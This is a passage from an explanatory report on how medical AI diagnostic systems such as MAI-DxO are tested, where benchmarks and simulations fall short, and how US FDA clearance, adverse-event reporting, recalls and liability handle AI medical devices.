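| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model, since GPT-5 alone was more than twice as accurate as the doctors. The five roles raised accuracy by about four percentage points and reduced testing costs by roughly $3,000 per case.

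### What a simulated patient leaves out

The gatekeeper has access to every symptom in the case file and answers questions about the patient's history in clinical language. In early trials it replied "not available" when someone ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, which hinted that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Microsoft's team therefore had it generate a fictional but plausible result that fitted the rest of the case. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies found eight questionable ones and none that gave away the diagnosis. But fictional results that always fit the case are probably less misleading than real ones, because a real blood test can come back normal in a patient who has the disease.

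Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives because none of the NEJM patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. A system that flagged a possible rare disease in everyone with a cough would not score lower for it on these cases, but in a clinic it would lead to tests for many healthy people.

The 325 emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice. They come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a public collection of emergency records, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The doctors did better on them than on the NEJM cases, as one would expect. MAI-DxO did slightly worse, possibly because the NEJM publishes cases with a firm answer, whereas an emergency record may contain only the diagnosis that seemed most likely when the patient left.

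The comparison with doctors is also narrow. In the 2025 version, the doctors were 21 generalists who spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. In practice they would refer many such patients to a specialist, and neither version included specialists. The doctors in the *Science* study scored 14 points higher when they were allowed to look things up, so working conditions evidently matter a lot. The result supports the claim that MAI-DxO outperforms a generalist working alone on written cases, but doesn't show that it would outperform a hospital.

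Another study, published in *Science* in April 2026, used real patients' cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI reasoning model the cases of patients the hospital's emergency department had already treated. They graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, and it matched or outperformed doctors in many of the comparisons. Using real cases avoided the problem of invented test results, but the model still depended on what staff had chosen to ask and record, and its answers could not affect anyone's care.

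*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* cites an earlier large study in which language models did poorly at recommending what to do for emergency patients. Both results can be right, because the models differ in age, and diagnosing a disease is a different task from deciding on treatment or admission.

### Changing the question but not the medicine

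Before such simulations, the usual evidence of a model's medical ability was an exam score. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4) correctly answered 95.6% to 97.2% of 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. However, a multiple-choice exam includes the right answer among the options, so a model might recognize it without being able to work it out.

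Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this in March and April 2025. They took 100 exam questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. In one, the correct answer had been "Reassurance", so a model that understood the case should have rejected the remaining original options and chosen the new one.

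All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each gave between 18 and 25 fewer correct answers. The two models with the smallest drops, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models partly match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. The altered question may also be harder, because choosing "none" requires ruling out every other option, not just recognising that "Reassurance" is right. Exam writers also seldom make "none" the correct answer, so a student who had learned this might make the same mistake. No doctors took the altered test, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to language models. The weakness still matters, because a doctor may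 ask a model which of three diseases a patient has when the patient has a fourth.

### Answering without the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took questions that come with a scan, a photograph or a microscope image and removed the image, whereas corruption tests degrade its pixels. Gu's team also works at Microsoft, and two of its members, Eric Horvitz and Matthew Lungren, worked on MAI-DxO as well.

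The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without the image. The first two columns cover questions from the NEJM and the medical journal *JAMA*. The last covers 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image.

| Model | NEJM | *JAMA* | Image essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81, 68 | 87, 83 | 66, 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80, 65 | 85, 75 | 67, 37 |
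| o3 | 81, 67 | 85, 83 | 62, 38 |

Guessing among five options would give 20%, so all three models did almost twice as well as chance on questions that should have been impossible without the image. Much of this advantage seems to have come from the options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. Some of these questions may have been in the models' training data, since many are online. Or the wrong options may have pointed to the right one, for example because the question writer chose diseases that resemble it.

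GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the same questions without the image, because it often refused to answer. Refusing would be correct in a clinic if a scan failed to upload, but the benchmark counts every refusal as an error. Gu and colleagues had instructed the models to reply only with one of the options, which discourages refusals, so the other models might refuse more often in an ordinary conversation.

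Some of the other changes are weaker evidence. Without the image, shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 38% to 32%, a difference of ten questions. With the image, it raised accuracy from 66% to 71%, a difference of eight questions. Gu and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to chance and the drop to reliance on the order of the options. The drop appeared in every model tested, which supports their explanation of it, but both changes are small.

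Gu and colleagues also swapped the image in 40 questions for one that matched a different option, so that a formerly wrong answer became right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. The researchers see the drop as a sign that the models rely on learned pairings of image and answer, but they accept that some of the new images may have been harder to read. A model that ignored the new image and repeated its old answer would have scored close to zero, so GPT-5 followed the new image in about half the cases.

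None of these tricks can explain MAI-DxO's score on the NEJM cases, because that test has no answer options. Memorization is also an unlikely explanation. In the 2025 version, the AI systems did at least as well on the 56 newest cases as on the older ones, and most of the newest cases appeared after the models' training data ended. But the gatekeeper describes each scan in words, so the simulation doesn't test whether a model can read the image itself.

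### Tests of later models

Developers have usually replaced the models in such a test by the time researchers publish it. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (June 2026) examined GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. It changed how a case was told but did not repeat the tests with missing options or images.

Emotional wording lowered one of GPT-5's scores by 39%, from 6.53 to 3.98, the largest such drop among the four models. In a test built around contradictions, GPT-5 reversed a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases while the other three models stayed right. Some models did better under stress, so the same wording can help one model and harm another. All four were equally good at judging which problem was most urgent, and changes in wording rarely altered that judgement. This is reassuring because a frightened patient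 is likely to write emotionally about an emergency.

*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, from September 2026, tested memorisation more directly. It compared the models' performance on published questions and on new ones that experts had written for the study, in two languages. The models got nearly all of them right, with no detectable difference between published and new questions, so at least in this subject they had not simply memorised the answers. Their errors were concentrated in questions that required calculating probabilities and in areas where the science is still changing.

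The large drops in the altered-question tests were measured in particular models from 2024 and 2025. Reasoning models already did better than the others in early 2025, and OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-5.5. Current models may have lost these weaknesses or kept some of them, and finding out would require running the same tests on them with the same questions.

### Fluent, specific and wrong

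*A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the typical failure of language models to their training. Most models learn by predicting the next word, which makes their text fluent but doesn't guarantee that it is true or logical. A wrong answer is written as confidently as a right one, with a named disease, a mechanism and a plan. Sha and colleagues consider false reassurance and omissions especially dangerous. A patient who reads that a symptom is harmless has no reason to ask again, and a doctor would have to read the whole record to notice that a summary left out a fact.

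DoNews describes a case from the *Science* paper in which a patient with scurvy, a lack of vitamin C, had suffered months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone concentrated on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and wrongly settled on an explanation that combined several factors. With MAI-DxO's five roles, the system connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, and a blood test confirmed scurvy.

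Explanations can make such errors harder to spot. When Gu and colleagues read the models' reasoning, they found correct answers supported by descriptions of images the models had never received. They also found step-by-step accounts that relied on features that weren't in the image. A doctor who read a description of a scan would naturally assume that the model had received it.

Asking another model for a second opinion may not help much, because different models can make the same errors. Two models that each got 5% of cases wrong would both be wrong in only one case in 400 if their errors were independent. But in the genetics study, models from different developers gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Comparing models' answers can't reveal an error they share. MAI-DxO is probably more exposed to this problem, because a single model plays all five roles. Having one role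 argue against the leading diagnosis can correct a hasty conclusion, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from the model.

A model could instead report its uncertainty. In the NEJM simulation, MAI-DxO's panel is supposed to commit to a diagnosis only when it is certain enough, but it was still wrong in about 51 of the 304 cases. Reported confidence would help a doctor only if it were clearly lower in those 51 cases than in the rest, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Gu and colleagues gave models a simple way to express doubt by replacing one wrong option with "Unknown". GPT-5's accuracy rose by about five points, which suggests that it ruled out "Unknown" as another wrong answer instead of using it to decline to answer.

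### When patients ask the chatbot themselves

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the trade site Cloud Wars. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant is better than its predecessors at recognising when someone may need urgent care, asking for missing context and explaining uncertainty. These are the right things to improve, but the claim that they have improved is OpenAI's own.

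At this scale, small error rates affect many people. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 230 million has an emergency, and the chatbot recognises 99% of those emergencies. It would miss 2,300 people a week. If it also wrongly advised 5% of the others, about 11.5 million people, to seek urgent care, only about 2% of its urgent warnings would be correct. The true rates may be quite different, but the same trade-off between misses and false alarms applies to sepsis alerts and fall detectors.

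A person at home also provides less information than a simulated patient. The gatekeeper has the whole case file and answers each question correctly. The scurvy patient might never have thought to mention the stomach operation or the lack of fruit, and whether the chatbot learned about them would depend on whether it asked and whether the patient understood why they mattered. The patient then has to pick the important advice out of a long answer and act on it. A high score for the model alone does not measure any of these steps.

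A chatbot user also cannot order a blood test. In the 2025 simulation, off-the-shelf models that ordered few tests diagnosed 30% to 50% of the cases, while those that ordered many diagnosed 70% to 79%. The models that ordered more tests were generally also the stronger ones, so the extra tests explain only part of the gap. Even so, a model's score in the full simulation poorly predicts how well it could diagnose from a typed description of symptoms.

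### Doctors who follow wrong advice

A doctor who uses the model is supposed to catch its errors, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, can get in the way. In an experiment that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, image-based explanations did little to protect clinicians from biased AI advice. A language model's explanations are in ordinary prose and may be more persuasive, whether or not they are right.

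However, disagreeing with a model more often can make diagnosis less accurate. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases, like MAI-DxO on the emergency set, and a doctor corrects 30% of its errors but wrongly overrules 10% of its correct answers. The corrections add 6 percentage points and the mistaken overrulings subtract 8, so the doctor is right in 78% of cases, compared with 80% for a doctor who always follows the model. Since the model is right four times as often as it is wrong, the doctor must be more than four times as likely to correct an error as to overrule a correct answer to improve on the model's accuracy. The better the model, the more selective the doctor has to be, which is very difficult when the model's output does not indicate uncertainty.

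Doctors may face legal pressure to agree with AI systems. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who go against an AI system's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor with a justified doubt might then follow the model anyway, and the hospital could no longer rely on doctors to catch the model's errors.

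### From simulations to clinics

Clinics already use language models, mostly for paperwork. DoNews reports that more than 100,000 clinicians use Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, which drafts notes and referral letters. Since September 2026, hospitals have also been able to connect ChatGPT for Healthcare to patient records in Epic's software, so staff can ask it to summarise test results and changes in medication. It links to the original entries so that doctors can check the summary against them, but the links don't make omissions easier to notice.

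Google's language model AMIE interviews patients. In a feasibility study with Beth Israel Deaconess, announced in October 2026, 98 patients described their symptoms to AMIE in a text conversation at home before coming to the clinic. As safeguards, a physician supervised every conversation live, and the patient's doctor could read the conversation or a summary of it before the appointment.

This design tests whether patients will use such a system and whether it can work within a clinic's routine. The study is too small to show that serious errors are rare. Even if none of the 98 conversations had contained a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. Because a physician was always watching, the study also can't show what would happen to patients who used AMIE unsupervised.

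Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO in the waiting room of the same hospital's emergency department. Patients will talk to the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' assessments. Because the doctors will make theirs independently, this is a fair test of accuracy on real people, including those with nothing seriously wrong, whom the NEJM cases left out. To find out whether patients do better when doctors see the system's advice, the hospital would have to show it to some doctors and not others, preferably at random.

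## US device approval and the reporting of failures

US regulators rarely require a company to test whether its medical AI improves patients' health before selling it. The FDA regulates much of this software as a medical device, and almost all the AI devices it has authorised reached the market because they resembled an earlier product.

### Clearance by similarity

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, describe three routes to the US market:

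- For 510(k) clearance, a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate.
- De Novo review covers new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, which have no predicate.
- Premarket approval is the strictest route. It is mainly for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

Of the 691 AI devices authorised by July 2023, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval. About a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) trace back to a device without AI.

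A company can show equivalence without a new clinical trial, often by testing its program on stored images with known diagnoses. Companies reported tests on existing data for 68.6% of AI devices for orthopaedic surgery and formal clinical trials for 8.6%, according to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*. For the other 22.8%, they reported no clinical testing and relied on the device's similarity to the predicate.

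Lin and colleagues warn that small risks can build up over generations of devices. If each new program's sensitivity to tumours were one percentage point lower than its predicate's, a test on 300 patients would be too small to reveal the difference. After five generations, sensitivity would have fallen from 95% to 90%, though each program had seemed equivalent to the one before.

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device, but only 24% of the summaries Lin and colleagues read reported the device's sensitivity, and 4.5% described the patients' demographics. FDA reviewers may have seen more evidence than the summaries include. A hospital that wants to know whether a device suits its patients usually has to ask the manufacturer or run its own test.

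The FDA reviews only products that meet the legal definition of a medical device, which covers products intended for uses such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The law also excludes some software, including programs that only encourage a healthy lifestyle, so a simple step counter needs no clearance. A watch maker that sells fall detection purely as a way to call for help can argue that the feature diagnoses nothing and is therefore not a medical device. If that argument holds, the FDA does not check how many falls the watch misses. A feature on the same watch that claims to diagnose an irregular heartbeat would meet the definition.

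### Three devices out of 1,357

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence on every AI device the FDA had listed by 5 December 2025. They searched an index of medical papers for the devices' names together with outcomes such as death or readmission. They also took trial registration numbers from the FDA's clearance summaries, read those trials' entries in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and searched for papers citing the numbers.

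They linked 34 of the devices (2.5%) to registered trials. Twelve had results in the registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed paper. Only three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the other trials measured accuracy. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

The 34 trials are probably an undercount. A trial that began after clearance would not appear in the clearance summary, and companies don't register every study. In a set half as large, Lin and colleagues found 53 devices with prospective data (collected for the study as patients came in). Abulibdeh and colleagues describe their 34 trials as prospective, but their table lists four as retrospective. The figure of three is better supported, because Lin and colleagues also found only three devices whose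 summaries reported patient outcomes.

However, not every device needs an outcome trial. For a program that measures liver volume on a scan, a comparison with expert measurements may be enough. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the devices by risk or by how much a doctor supervises them, so their count can't show how many lack evidence they should have. They also didn't compare the devices with ones that don't use AI.

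Outcome trials also need many patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose trials of at least 2,000 patients after clearance. A trial would need about 6,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the death rate from 10% to 8%. Such trials are most justified when a device's benefit depends on how people respond to it, as with a sepsis alert.

### From an error to a report

Once a device is on sale, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. A silent failure appears there only if someone notices the error, traces it to the software and files a report. If staff noticed 20% of a program's misses, traced 50% of those to the program and reported 20% of the ones they traced, the FDA would receive 20 reports for every 1,000 misses.

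*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it can be to trace an error. In 2019, a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a heart analysis that combines software with human analysts. The patient later developed severe chest pain, and a scan showed that the result had been wrong. The manufacturer reported an injury but concluded that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

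Some errors can't be detected from any single case. If a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% risk of a disease and only 30 have it, the model is badly calibrated. But the reporting system collects individual incidents, and an 80% risk estimate for any one of the 70 healthy patients would not look like a malfunction.

Babic and colleagues found 943 reports linked to the 823 cleared AI devices they studied, and fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Most reports concerned a laboratory system that identifies microbes or a blood glucose meter. The location of the event was missing from every report, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional. According to both reports filed as deaths, the device was not to blame.

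The number of reports is weak evidence of a device's safety. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before the maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. Two patients allege in lawsuits that the AI contributed to their strokes. The system's owner denies this and says there is no credible evidence of a link. Without the number of operations in each period, the reports can't show whether the risk increased.

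Companies and users may also disagree about what happened. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying the data. Even if the algorithm worked correctly in those cases, a display problem can prevent a doctor from seeing and treating an abnormal rhythm.

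### What recalls measure

A device is recalled only after someone finds a problem, so recalls also miss silent failures. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Part of this difference may be due to the age of the devices, since a recently cleared device can only have had an early recall.

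Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 903 devices.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 180 | 7.2% |
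| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Devices without a clinical study were recalled at three times the rate of those with one, but hardware may account for much of that gap. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a cracked probe handle, a faulty lock and lubricating grease that left marks on scans. Testing the machine-learning model would not have prevented any of these. Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware in their statistical model, unlike Lee and colleagues. For a typical radiology device with no other reported problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. These estimates are weak evidence that clinical studies prevent recalls.

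### Two years of unreviewed heart events

Philips runs a monitoring service for people who may have an abnormal heart rhythm. The patient wears a monitor at home, and software analyses the heart's electrical signal. A technician is supposed to review the events the software flags and notify the doctor of serious ones. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* reports that some events received between July 2022 and July 2024 never reached a technician. These events included ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal.

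The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) traces the failure to a disabled analysis step and lists the cause as "use error". The recall covers software versions 6.5 to 7.4, so the fault apparently lasted through several updates.

An algorithm had already identified these events, so a test of its accuracy would not have revealed the fault. Doctors received fewer notifications, as they would have if their patients' hearts were healthier. Philips could probably have found the problem sooner by comparing the number of events that arrived with the number that technicians reviewed.

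In December 2024, Philips wrote to 41,282 customers and offered to reprocess the recordings. Doctors had to choose which patients' data to check and inform anyone affected. The FDA put the recall in its most serious category and listed 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the issue. It found that events went unreviewed and that this could cause serious harm or death, but it does not say that the fault caused any of the reported injuries or deaths. The FDA does not describe the algorithm as machine learning, but the same fault could leave a machine-learning model's detections unreviewed.

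Companies sometimes know about a problem long before they report it. The FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), a warning letter to the maker of another heart monitor, describes a device that stopped transmitting after 500 automatically detected events, a limit the labelling did not disclose to doctors. Inspectors found that complaints about the limit went back to at least 2019 and included two deaths. According to an FDA inspection record, one customer complained that 32 minutes of a life-threatening rhythm went unreported for a week. iRhythm's own investigation indicated that the device had reached its limit.

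iRhythm replied that the limit was part of the design and that it notified doctors when a patient came close to it. RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA also cited the company for late reporting. According to the FDA, iRhythm learned of at least two deaths in October 2021 but did not report them until September 2022. The deadline is 30 days.

### New rules and new reporting channels

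The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI and, in the 2027 fiscal year, to finalise its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It may have fewer experts to do this work, as Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department says it is still recruiting and applies the same standards as before.

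In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Its discussion paper proposes grading each device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also discusses testing a device's "competency", somewhat as an examiner would test a doctor's.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two risk factors but objects to broad competency tests in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants companies to test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to count both missed emergencies and needless referrals. This would produce clearer error rates, but people can ask a chatbot about almost any illness, so some uses will always remain untested. Law360's *FDA 'Competency'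 Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

ECRI, a nonprofit that works on medical device safety, has opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors. The network has begun to receive reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, announced in November 2026 that the organisation also had an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. He gave no timetable, budget or list of hospitals.

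The measurement project could do more about silent failures than the network, which still depends on someone noticing the error. If hospitals compared a device's outputs with what later happened to patients, they could find misses that nobody had reported. They would face the same delays and feedback as hospitals that monitor their own models.

The European Union puts more of these duties into law. Its medical device rules already require manufacturers to issue field safety notices, which tell users about corrective action, and national regulators publish them. The AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI, including AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess. Manufacturers must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and monitor the device after sale. The Act originally applied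 these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

### Who answers for an error

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that US healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The providers argue that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Doctors usually can't inspect the training data, and they can't tell from seeing one patient at a time whether a model's risks are too high on average.

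The case for holding doctors and hospitals responsible is that developers don't control how people use their products. Babic and colleagues found many reports of user error, such as putting an expired test strip in a glucose meter. Abulibdeh and colleagues want liability rules to make clear that providers who use poorly validated tools take on some of the risk. The Chamber asks the FDA to take account of any qualified person who reviews an output before anyone acts on it, which would make clinicians part of the case that a device is safe.

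Schabacker doubts that such a review offers much protection if the reviewer only glances at an X-ray. He advises hospitals to measure how often reviewers catch serious errors and to decide, before installing a device, who can switch it off.

Developers have a weaker defence against liability when clinicians couldn't have caught the error, as when a model misses a tumour that the doctor can't see either. Hospitals are better placed to prevent errors that come from their own settings, such as an alarm threshold copied from another hospital. The FDA can decide what evidence developers must provide, but courts will still decide who pays when a patient is harmed.
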